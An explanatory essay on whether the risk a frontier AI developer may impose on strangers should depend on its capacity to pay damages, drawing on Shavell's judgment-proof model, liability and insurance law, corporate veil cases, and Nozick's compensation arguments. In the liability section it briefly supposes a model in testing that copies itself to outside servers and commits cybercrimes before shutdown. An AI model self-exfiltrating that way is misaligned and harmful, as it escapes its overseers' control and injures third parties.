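# Should Acceptable AI Risk Depend on a Developer's Ability to Pay for Harm?

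## What the question means

Acceptable risk is the level of risk to other people that the law, or a moral standard, permits someone to impose. Factories and airlines impose some risk, and so do frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of their models helped an attacker shut down a power grid or design a virus, the losses could fall on millions of people who had never dealt with the company. The law usually responds to such harm by making whoever is responsible pay. But a company can pay only what it has, and some possible disasters would cost more than any company has. The question is whether the risk a developer may impose should depend on how much harm it could pay for.

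Two hypothetical developers release the same model with the same safeguards, and each release has the same chance of doing $500 billion of damage to strangers. Victims could collect $2 billion from the first developer and $200 billion from the second. If the damage occurs, the first developer's victims will recover less than half a cent for each dollar they lost, while the second's will recover 40 cents.

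Both firms are judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) applies this term to any person or firm that cannot pay in full the amount for which it is legally liable, so even a rich company is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. The example therefore compares two firms that could not fully compensate their victims, one of which would fall much further short than the other.

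### Four answers

One answer is that a richer company may take more risk because it can compensate its victims. On this view, victims have little left to complain about once a company has paid for the damage it did, and a company with $200 billion can pay for damage that would bankrupt a company with $2 billion. But the richer company would still leave $300 billion of the damage unpaid, so its wealth might entitle it to take more risk than its rival, but not this particular risk.

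A stricter view is that no one may impose a risk of harm they could not pay for. Taken literally, this view would forbid both releases. One economic reason for it is Shavell's (2005) finding that people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause will engage in a risky activity too often. A milder version is a financial responsibility requirement, which allows an activity only to those who hold a set amount of assets, insurance or other security. The $200 billion developer might well meet such a requirement when the $2 billion developer would not.

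Wealth could also raise the standard of care that a firm owes. A developer with $200 billion can afford longer testing and a larger security team, and perhaps it ought to pay for them. English law contains a similar idea. In 2000 the Court of Appeal considered a landslip that had destroyed a clifftop hotel in Scarborough, where the local council owned the slope between the hotel and the sea. According to e-lawresources' case note on *Holbeck Hall Hotel Limited v Scarborough Borough Council*, the court held that the scope of a landowner's duty in such a case depends partly on the landowner's resources, and it found the council not liable. However, the court's reason was that the hazard had arisen naturally, whereas an AI developer creates its own. Also, if rich firms owe more care because they are rich, poor firms may owe less, and strangers would get the least protection from the companies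 least able to compensate them.

The remaining answer is that the limit should be the same for everyone, because the victim's risk is the same whoever imposes it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes roughly this position on industrial hazards. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the figure for workers. For a single major industrial site, HSE proposed to treat an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on studies of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged only just tolerable, and it warned against applying the number to very different kinds of hazard. The form of the rule is still relevant here, because it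 depends on the frequency of the accident and the number of deaths, and not on the owner's finances.

A firm that stays under these limits must still adopt a further precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, as HSE explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. One rule of thumb, from a 1987 nuclear inquiry, lets the cost reach ten times the benefit where the risk to the public is high. On those figures a firm would have to spend up to about £10 million on a measure expected to prevent one death, whether it had £20 million in the bank or £20 billion. HSE said that a firm's ability to afford a measure "is not a legitimate factor in the assessment of costs", because it wanted a level playing field. These figures are only a guide, since HSE has no formula for gross disproportion and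 leaves the judgement to each case. It is now reviewing the guidelines for inspectors that date from the same period.

Two people who face the same chance of injury are not in the same position if only one of them would be compensated, and an equal limit on risk does not account for this difference. Anyone who defends the equal limit has to explain why the difference should not affect whether a developer is permitted to proceed, or address it with another rule.

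### Harm, liability and insurance

The question concerns third parties, people who are neither the developer nor its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt strangers, and gives AI examples of both. A business might use another firm's AI coding agent, which introduces a bug and brings down a major technology platform. The loss then falls on a customer, at least at first. Or a model still in testing might copy itself to outside servers and commit several serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Customers can refuse to buy a product with a bad record, or pay less for it, which puts pressure on the seller even where the courts are weak. The escaped model's victims can't apply this pressure, so more of the pressure on the developer has to come from the threat of legal liability, and its ability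 to pay matters more.

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size in dollars. If the $500 billion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, its expected harm is $500 million for both developers. An activity that is certain to do exactly $500 million of damage has the same expected harm, but either developer could pay for that damage in full. Ability to pay therefore depends on how large the harm could be, and two risks with the same expected harm can leave victims in quite different positions.

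Whether a developer owes anything depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under negligence it must pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that the difference is large for AI. Courts in negligence cases ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was speeding or texting, and seldom consider whether the trip was worth the danger to others. On his reading of American law, a developer that ran all the standard tests before a release would probably not be liable if someone then bypassed the safeguards and used the model for a huge internet scam. This would be true even if the engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to survive. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they already do to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

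Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave victims worse off than negligence would, if the gain in safety is smaller than the rise in what they must pay to insure themselves against injury. The choice of rule still matters to the argument that a rich firm may run more risk because it can compensate victims. That argument requires the firm to have a duty to pay as well as the money, and under negligence a developer with $200 billion owes its victims nothing if it took reasonable care.

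Company law also limits who pays. Shareholders normally have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. When Trout reviewed the finances of AI companies in 2025, he treated Elon Musk's xAI as a special case, partly because the world's richest man backed it. But a backer's fortune helps victims only if he has made a binding commitment to pay or chooses to.

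A developer can also buy liability insurance. The insurer charges a premium and promises to pay damages the developer owes, up to a stated limit. In the simplest models, the premium equals the chance of a claim multiplied by the amount of cover, so $1 billion of cover against a 1 in 1,000 risk would cost $1 million. Real premiums also include the insurer's expenses and profit.

Insurance creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Shavell showed that the effect depends on what the insurer can observe. In his example of a nuclear plant, an insurer can cheaply verify that a safety device is in place and reduce the premium, which gives the owner a reason to install it. But if the insurer cannot tell how well the owner trains its operators, an insured owner has less reason to train them. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier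 AI Firms*, points out that a judgment-proof firm has much the same problem even without insurance, because the public bears any loss beyond the firm's means.

### Capacity to absorb harm

A developer's capacity to absorb harm is the amount it could pay victims after a disaster. The money can come from assets that victims can reach (A), insurance that covers the event (I), and security posted in advance, such as a bond (S). If the harm is H, victims receive at most the smaller of H and A + I + S. Any harm above A + I + S is the excess harm.

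Each component of a developer's ability to pay can be smaller than it looks. Lenders with security over a company's assets usually collect before accident victims do. Much of what an AI start-up owns is also hard to sell in a crisis. Trout observed that such firms consist largely of algorithms, know-how and staff, and that the staff can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. He also thought existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the AI disasters people fear most.

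A developer's capacity to pay for harm is different from its appetite for risk, though people easily confuse the two. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. It adds that tolerances may differ with "organizational priorities and resource considerations". This sensibly describes how companies behave, and NIST does not prescribe any particular tolerance. But a company's readiness to risk its own future does not show how much strangers could recover from it if it harmed them. For example, a start-up with little to lose may have a large appetite for risk and almost no capacity to pay for harm.

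Market value is also misleading, because a company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster that made the company liable for $500 billion would destroy most of those expectations on the same day. Trout thought in 2025 that OpenAI or Anthropic might still be able to meet a sudden liability by raising new capital, but he was unsure how investors would react, and a rush to sell shares could instead push the company into bankruptcy. The $200 billion developer in the example would need a market value well above $200 billion.

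A developer's skill at preventing harm is also separate from its ability to pay for it. Skill lowers the probability of a disaster, whereas ability to pay determines who bears the cost if one happens. Safety research has heavy upfront costs, so richer developers may be safer on average. If so, a regulator can try to measure their safety and give them credit for it, without treating wealth as a substitute. The example holds the probability of disaster equal to keep skill separate from ability to pay.

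Finally, society's resilience is separate from either developer's ability to pay. Spare generators, good backups and hospitals with free beds would reduce the $500 billion in harm whichever company had released the model. A government might also use public money to rescue the victims. That would depend on the government's capacity, and it would be odd to let a developer run more risk because taxpayers stood ready to pay.

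### Deterrence and compensation

Making injurers pay serves two purposes, deterrence and compensation. The prospect of paying gives a firm a reason to take care or to stay out of the activity altogether, and the payment itself repairs some of the victims' loss. Friedman therefore finds that when an AI firm cannot pay, it has too little reason to be careful and its victims receive too little compensation.

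An arrangement can compensate victims without giving developers a reason to take care, as a disaster fund drawn from general taxation would. A fine that goes to the treasury gives developers that reason but doesn't compensate victims. Weil's proposal for near misses partly resembles the fine. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that reveals a risk of catastrophe, he would have courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' loss, to make the developer pay for the larger risk it ran. The people whom the catastrophe would have hurt receive nothing, but the developer has a reason to prevent it. Weil makes the same distinction when he criticises the Price-Anderson Act, the American law of 1957 that caps what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. In his view, a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. If the purpose is to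 reduce catastrophic risk, the cap removes the incentive to take care where it matters most.

The case for giving a richer firm more freedom rests mainly on compensation. The case for barring firms that cannot pay can rest on compensation or on encouraging care, and the choice affects what firms must do to be allowed to operate. Suppose the $2 billion developer obtains a $198 billion guarantee from a bank or a government. Victims could then collect $200 billion from either company, so if only compensation matters, the law should treat the two the same. Whether the smaller company will also take as much care depends on the guarantee's terms. A guarantor that inspects the developer's work and charges more for riskier models gives it a reason to be careful. A free and unconditional guarantee adds no such reason, even though victims would be just as well paid.

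## Why injurers who cannot pay take too little care

An injurer cannot lose more than it has. If $2 billion in damages would bankrupt a developer, it is no worse off when the damages are $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend money on preventing the additional harm. Shavell based a model of accidents on this observation in 1986, and economists who study pollution and lawyers who write about AI still start from it.

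### Shavell's model

In the model, an injurer chooses an amount x to spend on care. Care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which exceeds the injurer's assets, y. Potential victims can do nothing to protect themselves.

Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

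x + p(x)·h.

Under strict liability the injurer owes h but can pay only y. If it cares only about its average return, it minimises

x + p(x)·min(y, h).

Another dollar of care benefits society on net if it reduces the expected harm by more than a dollar, but the injurer spends that dollar only if it reduces the injurer's own expected payment by more than a dollar. Suppose h is the harm, y is the most the injurer can pay, and p′(x) is the change in the probability of harm from one more dollar of care. The socially optimal level of care is where −p′(x)·h = 1, but the injurer stops where −p′(x)·y = 1. Because y is smaller than h and care has diminishing returns, the injurer stops too early. Poorer injurers stop even earlier, and Shavell proved that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all.

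Being unable to pay for the full harm also leads injurers to engage in activities they should avoid. Society gains from an activity only if the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)·h, at the best level of care. The injurer goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus its expected liability, x + p(x)·y, at the level of care it prefers. This threshold falls as the injurer's assets, y, fall. In Shavell's example, an electric company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

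In the opening example, the two developers used the same safeguards. Left to themselves, they would probably choose different ones. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling spending on care halves the chance of the $500 billion disaster, and that spending $500 million reduces it to 1 in 1,000. The table shows the best outcome for society and what each developer would do under strict liability.

| | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Benefit needed to justify release |
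|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $500 million | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |
| $200 billion developer | $316 million | about 1 in 630 | $632 million |
| $2 billion developer | $32 million | about 1 in 63 | $63 million |

The $2 billion developer would release a model that earned it $100 million, even though at its level of care the expected harm to strangers is about $7.9 billion. These figures depend on an invented relation between spending and risk, and on the assumption that the developer's earnings are the only benefit of the release. If the model would speed up medical research for people who pay little or nothing for it, some releases that fall below the $1 billion mark would still be worthwhile.

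### Two developers and one precaution

Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of the $500 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It reduces society's expected loss by 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million, ten times its cost. The $200 billion developer reduces its own expected loss by $200 million, so it takes the precaution. The $2 billion developer would save only $2 million, so it does not take it.

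Here the richer firm is safer because it is richer, even if its staff are no more skilled or caring. This supports letting acceptable risk depend on wealth, but the support weakens as the possible harm grows. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and he warns that an AI system might be used to spread something worse. Suppose a precaution against a disaster of that size costs $1 billion and again cuts the chance by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $16 billion to society. It is still worth only $200 million to the $200 billion developer, because the smaller disaster would already have taken everything the firm has. That is less than the precaution costs, so both developers refuse to take it.

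For precautions that would each cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, wealth therefore changes the decision only when the cost is between $2 million and $200 million. Both firms would pay for a cheaper precaution, and neither would pay for a more expensive one. Holding back a major model for several months could easily cost more than $200 million. This limit on what even the richer firm would spend is one reason to charge developers for near misses, as Weil proposes, while they can still pay.

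### Negligence and strict liability

Shavell found that a lack of assets reduces care less under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, an injurer that takes due care, the level the court requires, owes nothing. The last few dollars spent to reach that level therefore save the injurer much more than they would under strict liability, where more care makes a payment less likely but never rules it out.

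In the illustration above, suppose the courts set due care at the socially best level, $500 million. The $200 billion developer complies, because spending that much frees it from liability, while spending less would bring a total expected cost of at least $632 million. Under strict liability it would have spent only $316 million on care. The $2 billion developer ignores the standard, because doing so has an expected cost of only $63 million. With these numbers, any developer with assets above $125 billion, a quarter of the possible harm, would comply. Shavell's general result is that injurers begin to take proper care at some level of assets below the harm they could do.

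However, a negligence rule does not stop firms from engaging in a dangerous activity too often, even if they take due care each time. Once the richer developer has taken due care, victims bear the remaining expected harm of $500 million. The developer will therefore release any model worth more than $500 million to it. That threshold would be $632 million under strict liability and $1 billion if the developer had to count all the harm.

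The advantage in care also depends on the courts knowing what due care is. This is hard to determine even in an established industry, and frontier AI has had little time to develop settled practices. If a court accepted $100 million of standard tests as sufficient, the richer developer would have no reason to spend more. The chance of disaster would then be 1 in 200, about three times as high as under strict liability. This is a realistic worry if Weil is right that courts mostly ask whether a developer ran the usual tests. A court could also demand too much, in which case a developer might give up on meeting the standard and accept liability instead.

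### Going without insurance

A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy full insurance, which would make it pay for the whole expected harm through its premiums. Shavell imagines someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that this person would never have borne.

The proportions can be more extreme for AI developers. At a 1 in 1,000 risk, full cover against the $500 billion disaster would cost at least $500 million. Only $2 million of that premium would protect the smaller developer's own assets, and the other $498 million would cover harm to others that the developer could not pay for itself. For the $200 billion developer, the split would be $200 million and $300 million. Partial cover is no better in the model, because a $100 billion policy would all go to the victims and still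 leave either company bankrupt.

Shavell proved that a risk-neutral injurer who cannot pay for the harm never buys insurance, and that a risk-averse one buys it only above a certain level of wealth. Under a negligence rule neither buys any, because taking due care is a cheaper way to avoid liability, although uncertainty about what courts will require could change that. He also noted that partial insurance can make sense if losses vary in size, so a developer might sensibly insure against ordinary lawsuits and leave the largest disasters uncovered.

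Requiring firms to buy full liability insurance makes them count the whole expected harm when they decide whether to engage in an activity, but it also creates moral hazard. If Shavell's nuclear plant owner is worth $200 million and must buy a $1 billion policy, it may skip inspections that it would have paid for if its own money were at risk. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared this effect. Shavell returned to compulsory insurance in 2005, comparing it with minimum asset rules.

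### Keeping assets out of reach

Shavell's model treats an injurer's assets as fixed, but a company can choose how much of its assets to expose to liability. The $200 billion developer could release its model through a subsidiary that holds $2 billion. If the courts treat the subsidiary as a separate company, the $50 million precaution is again worth only $2 million to the group. The developer could also leave the dangerous work to an independent firm with few assets.

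Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour in industries with serious occupational risks. Diseases caused by work can take years to appear and then lead to very large claims. This gives an employer a strong reason to avoid paying and time to arrange it, for instance by moving the hazardous stage of production into a small company that may have closed before anyone sues. They argued that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s had encouraged such moves. They analysed how small firms entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked the new rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

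Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, objected that the entry of new firms does not by itself prove that anyone was hiding assets. In his model every firm can pay in full. When liability rises, and rises most for the last units a firm produces, each existing firm does best by producing less, which leaves room for newcomers. The industry ends up with more and smaller firms, yet output and safety are both at their best levels.

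Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used differences in state laws on toxic sites to study accidental releases of pollution. Strict liability made these releases less frequent and less severe, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced the choice of law. Small firms may have specialised in the riskier processes, which fits the idea that dangerous work moves to companies with less to lose. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so the results offer little support for the idea that many new ones formed.

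A Supreme Court decision allowed a closer test. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of toxic sites must pay to clean them up, but some could not. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from Asarco, and recovered a fraction of each claim after the companies went bankrupt. When a subsidiary was insolvent, courts in some parts of the country made its parent company pay if the parent controlled it or could have controlled it. Other courts made the parent pay only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader standards in *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that a parent now pays only if it abused the corporate form or managed the polluting operations itself.

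Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used data on 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003 to compare plants in regions where the decision newly protected parents with plants in regions where parents were already protected. Their main analysis compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants, and by about 17% at those with publicly traded parents. It did not rise at plants with no parent company, which the decision should not have affected.

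Neither output nor employment changed noticeably, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. Instead, the plants became 15% to 17% less likely to modify equipment or processes in ways that reduce pollution. The changes were concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model predicts. Subsidiaries also became about one percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, from an average of 4.3%.

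The pollution estimate is open to serious doubt. Nearly 85% of the observations recorded no ground pollution, and because zero has no logarithm, Akey and Appel added one pound to each figure before taking logs. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, showed that this common method can get even the direction of an effect wrong. They exactly reproduced one of the simpler estimates, an increase of 0.047 on the log scale. They then used Poisson regression, which can handle zeros directly, and got −0.050 with a standard error of 0.138. This result is compatible with pollution rising or falling by roughly a quarter, so it doesn't show that pollution fell, but it removes the evidence that pollution rose. Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Robustness and Publication Bias in Log-Like Specifications*, reanalysed 46 papers that rely on similar methods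 and found that modest changes altered the statistical significance of 14% to 37% of the main estimates.

The finding about equipment is more reliable, because it depends only on whether a plant made a change at all and doesn't use the disputed logarithm. It is also a more direct measure of care than pounds of pollution. It is reasonable to conclude that subsidiaries took fewer precautions when the law protected their parent companies, though how much more they polluted as a result is uncertain.

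Other research points the same way but proves less. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, an extra layer of companies within a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. The layers may have weakened the incentive to be careful, or groups may have added layers around plants that were already dirty, which would still suggest that they were shielding their assets. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2015) examines a well-known example from English law. In 1990 the Court of Appeal refused to hold Cape Industries, a British asbestos manufacturer, responsible to American plaintiffs with industrial diseases for what its subsidiaries had done.

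An AI developer could copy these arrangements only in part. Company leaders usually decide whether to release a frontier model, and a parent company that trains a model and decides when to release it resembles the operator of a plant much more than a distant shareholder. It would probably remain liable under a rule like the one in *Bestfoods*. A sudden attack on a power grid would also leave no time for the slow exit that Ringleb and Wiggins described. The developer could more easily shed liability for what happens after release if it licensed the model to thinly funded companies that adapt and resell it.

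### How well the model fits AI firms

In Shavell's model the injurer can lose only the assets that victims could take, but shareholders can lose more than that. The $2 billion developer might have a market value of $60 billion because investors expect large profits later, and bankruptcy would destroy all of it. The $50 million precaution would then be worth $60 million to shareholders, so they would want the company to take it, even though victims could still collect only $2 billion. Market value therefore affects a firm's incentive to be careful, although it is a poor measure of the firm's ability to compensate victims. But the $1 billion precaution against the $16 trillion disaster would be worthwhile for shareholders only if the company were worth more than $1 trillion.

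Fear of bankruptcy should make some developers more careful than we would expect from their assets alone. Trout accepts that a firm intent on survival takes more care as its risk of insolvency grows. But an investor who owns small stakes in fifty start-ups expects many of them to fail, and may not mind much whether one fails because of a lawsuit or a lack of sales.

Managers are in a different position, since a founder may have almost all of their wealth in one company. That could make them cautious, but it depends on how the company pays them. Stock options gain value when the share price rises and cannot fall below zero, so they reward big gambles. In Akey and Appel's data, the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rewarded volatility. Trout adds that young industries attract overconfident founders, who may take too little care because they underestimate the chance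 of a disaster. The threat of prison could still deter managers whose companies have no money left. Shavell considered this remedy but warned that criminal penalties are costly for society to impose.

A developer's concern for its reputation protects strangers less than customers, because strangers can't stop buying its product. Trout notes that firms with similar products may compete to be the safest, but if a model helps someone design a virus, its customers may have no complaint about the product. They might still leave after a public scandal, and governments might restrict the whole industry. But rivals would share the resulting losses, as nuclear companies did after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the developer that caused the harm would have considered only its own share when deciding how much care to take.

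Poor firms could be more careful than the model implies if care costs money. Shavell treated care as effort, which does not use up a firm's assets. But when a firm near bankruptcy spends money on care, some of that money would otherwise have gone to its victims. Trout cites work by the economist Randolph Beard showing that this effectively subsidizes precautions that make an accident less likely. The subsidy is tiny for rare disasters, because a firm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of bankruptcy still bears 99.9 cents of each dollar it spends on care.

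Competition to be first probably matters far more. Friedman describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm might prefer that all slow down, but none can trust the others to do so. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he had held back on AI and robotics until he concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Friedman bases his argument on incentives and statements like this one, and does not measure how much the race has reduced care.

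The race is especially harmful when a firm cannot pay for the damage it might do. Suppose that finishing first is worth $100 billion more than finishing second, and that the $50 million precaution delays the release enough to cut a developer's chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points. The delay costs the developer $200 million on average, bringing the precaution's total cost to $250 million. A firm that could pay for the full $500 billion of harm would still take the precaution, because it would save the firm $500 million on average. A developer with only $200 billion would save $200 million, so it would refuse a precaution that it would have taken without the race. The race can also deter this developer from a precaution that costs $1 million and saves it $2 million, if the delay reduces its chance of finishing first by just 1 in 50,000.

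The leading AI developer's high market value gives its shareholders a reason to avoid disaster, whereas a developer that expects to fail unless it catches up has little to lose. Akey and Appel found a similar pattern among polluters, where parent companies that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities accounted for much of the change, perhaps because they needed cash more urgently than they feared a future claim. A struggling AI developer might skip months of testing for the same reason, and the threat of damages it could never pay would do little to deter it.

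## Does being able to compensate make a risk acceptable?

A developer with enough money could promise to pay for any damage it does, and keep the promise. One might think that this entitles it to run the risk. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Imposing a risk on people is wrong because it may leave them worse off.
2. Full compensation leaves people no worse off.
3. So anyone who can guarantee full compensation may impose the risk.

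The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick examined this reasoning in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He defined full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off, by the victim's own preferences, than if the act had never happened, though victims must take reasonable steps to limit their losses. If an AI developer's system causes a house fire, the developer must therefore make up for the owner's year in a rented flat as well as rebuild the house.

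The conclusion requires guaranteed compensation, so even the $200 billion developer could not rely on it for a $500 billion disaster. That developer could try to rely on it for a $50 billion blackout, which would cause far more damage than the $2 billion developer could pay for.

### Consent and fear

If someone takes a neighbour's car without asking and leaves its full value in cash on the doorstep, the owner is no poorer but still has a complaint, because the taker decided both that the sale would happen and at what price. Nozick pointed out that if takers owe only full compensation, the price is always the one that suits them best. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to a developer, and the people it endangers would together have accepted the risk for $200 million. If the developer needed their agreement, they could hold out for a share of the $800 million difference, but if it only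 has to compensate them, it keeps the whole difference.

One objection is that nobody can negotiate with everyone a blackout might affect. Nozick accepted that people may sometimes act first and compensate later, when finding the potential victims and asking them would be impossible or extremely expensive. But he did not think that saving the cost of negotiation could justify acts with only marginal benefits. He also admitted that allowing acts whose benefits are "great enough" helps little unless society has some way to decide which acts qualify. For frontier AI, a legislature or regulator could decide. Permission would then depend on a public judgement of the benefits and the danger, and the developer's ability to pay would be at most one condition.

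Some risks also harm people by making them afraid. Nozick imagined a stranger who announces that he may break your arm in the next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even someone who thought $2,000 a good price for a broken arm would spend the month afraid. The stranger could pay his victim for that fear too, but if the law allowed such attacks, many people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick thought this gave the public a legitimate reason to ban the attacks outright. The reason doesn't apply to every kind of loss, because someone who hears that a stranger may borrow their car and pay for the inconvenience would not spend the month afraid.

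A very rich developer might offer to pay everyone its plans frightened. Nozick thought that almost nobody could afford this, and that people would still worry about threats they had not heard of. A better reply is that a small risk spread over many people may frighten no one. However, several developers could each impose a risk too small to notice and together create one that people fear. It would then be hard to say which developer owed compensation for the fear. Nozick also conceded that fear would be a shallow reason for a ban if people who grew up with such dangers got used to them. People may get used to AI in the same way, but that would not reduce the risk.

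### Putting a price on death

The premise that full compensation leaves people no worse off fails most plainly when the victim dies. Money can support the victim's children, but it cannot restore the victim to the position they would have been in. Taken strictly, a rule that people must compensate for harm or refrain from causing it therefore forbids any act that kills, however rich the person responsible.

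Defenders of the argument can reply that the developer should pay people for bearing the risk, before anyone dies. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen explains in *Tort Damages* (1998), a survey of economic research, why this costs much less than compensating for a death. Perhaps no sum could compensate someone for their own death, but a healthy person may accept a small sum for a small chance of it, partly because they are still alive to enjoy the money. Suppose each of a million people would accept $5 to bear a one in a million chance of death. The payments total $5 million and the expected number of deaths is one, so economists would call $5 million the value of a life. Arlen reported estimates mostly between $3 million and $6 million.

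Nozick suggested another way to reach the same result. The law could require a payment to the estate of anyone killed, and people could, while alive, sell their right to that payment to a company that bought many such rights.

Paying people before exposing them to a risk avoids the problem that the dead can't be compensated, but it weakens the case for giving rich firms more freedom. A developer that pays in advance needs only enough money to cover the price of the risk, which is far less than the cost of the disaster. For the $500 billion disaster, the expected harm is only $500 million. The people at risk might want more than that, since most people dislike large gambles, but the $2 billion developer could pay twice that amount and still have half its money. If advance payment makes a risk acceptable, both developers can buy permission, and the difference in their ability to absorb harm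 hardly matters. The main obstacle would be finding and paying millions of people, which Nozick thought enormously cumbersome.

The amount of compensation also depends on who the victims are. American courts base damages for a death on the victim's lost wages and medical expenses, plus an award for pain and suffering. Yet *Misalignments in Tort Law* points out that the same courts require people to take equal care towards the rich and the poor. The compensation argument includes no such requirement. Suppose a blackout would kill 10,000 people in whichever city it struck. The developer would owe $20 billion if the victims' lost earnings averaged $2 million each, but only $2 billion if they averaged $200,000. A developer with $2 billion could guarantee payment only in the poorer city, so the argument would allow it to endanger that city but not the richer one.

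Damages based on what people would accept beforehand have a similar defect, because someone who is short of money will usually accept less. The best reply is to use one figure for everybody. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn British document for inspectors of major chemical sites, valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, whoever might die. But a single figure will leave some people worse off by their own standards, so it is not full compensation in Nozick's sense. The state sets it as a price for endangering people, and could set it higher or lower.

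A developer's wealth does not guarantee that its victims will be paid. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* cites research on an "unprecedented number" of defendants that have filed for bankruptcy to deal with mass injury claims, although many were not in financial distress. Other creditors often do better than injured people in a bankruptcy, so a developer that was still rich the day after the blackout might pay its victims only part of what it owed them.

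### Nozick on people who cannot pay

If people were free to take risks only when they could compensate their victims, poorer people would lose much of their freedom, because many ordinary acts put others in some danger. Nozick was reluctant to accept this, but he also considered the victims and asked, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?"

Nozick's main example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Other people may forbid him to drive, but in a society that depends on cars, the ban puts him at a serious disadvantage. Nozick held that those who gain safety from the ban must compensate him for that disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. He called this the principle of compensation. It reverses the usual direction of payment, since the potential victims pay the person who would have endangered them. If the added safety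 is worth less to the public than driving is to him, they will not be willing to pay, and he may go on driving.

The duty covers only people whom a ban leaves disadvantaged compared with the normal situation, and many people who lose money from a ban are not. Nozick considered a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient but very dangerous process. If his neighbours stop him, he loses his most profitable option, but he can still make a living in safer ways, so they owe him nothing. Likewise, you owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you.

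A start-up barred from training a frontier model because it could not pay for a disaster is in much the same position as the manufacturer. Its founders have other profitable things to do, and hardly anyone trains such models. Small businesses would have a stronger claim to compensation if a rule barred them from using ordinary AI tools because they lacked insurance, and most of their competitors already relied on those tools.

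Nozick knew that much depends on how one describes an activity, because the manufacturer could say that he was only earning a living. He admitted that he was not completely comfortable with a principle whose details he had not worked out. He needed it for his larger argument that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, contends that this argument fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, a government that bars poor developers still has to consider what they lose.

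### Justifying a risk to each person

Nozick became interested in compensation partly because he had difficulty saying how much risk violates a person's rights. If stealing a penny violates them, it is hard to explain why a small chance of losing a leg does not. Yet banning every such risk would stop most of ordinary life, and any particular cut-off looks arbitrary. Nozick discussed Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose the normal risks of life because each would gain the same freedom in return. This bargain suits drivers well but frontier developers badly, because the people developers endanger have no comparable power to endanger them.

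Contractualists judge a risk by the objections individuals could raise to it. According to T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so a small benefit to each of ten million people cannot outweigh one person's death. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) applies the theory to air travel. In its example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling debris. On average, ten of them will be injured. One of the injured is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm.

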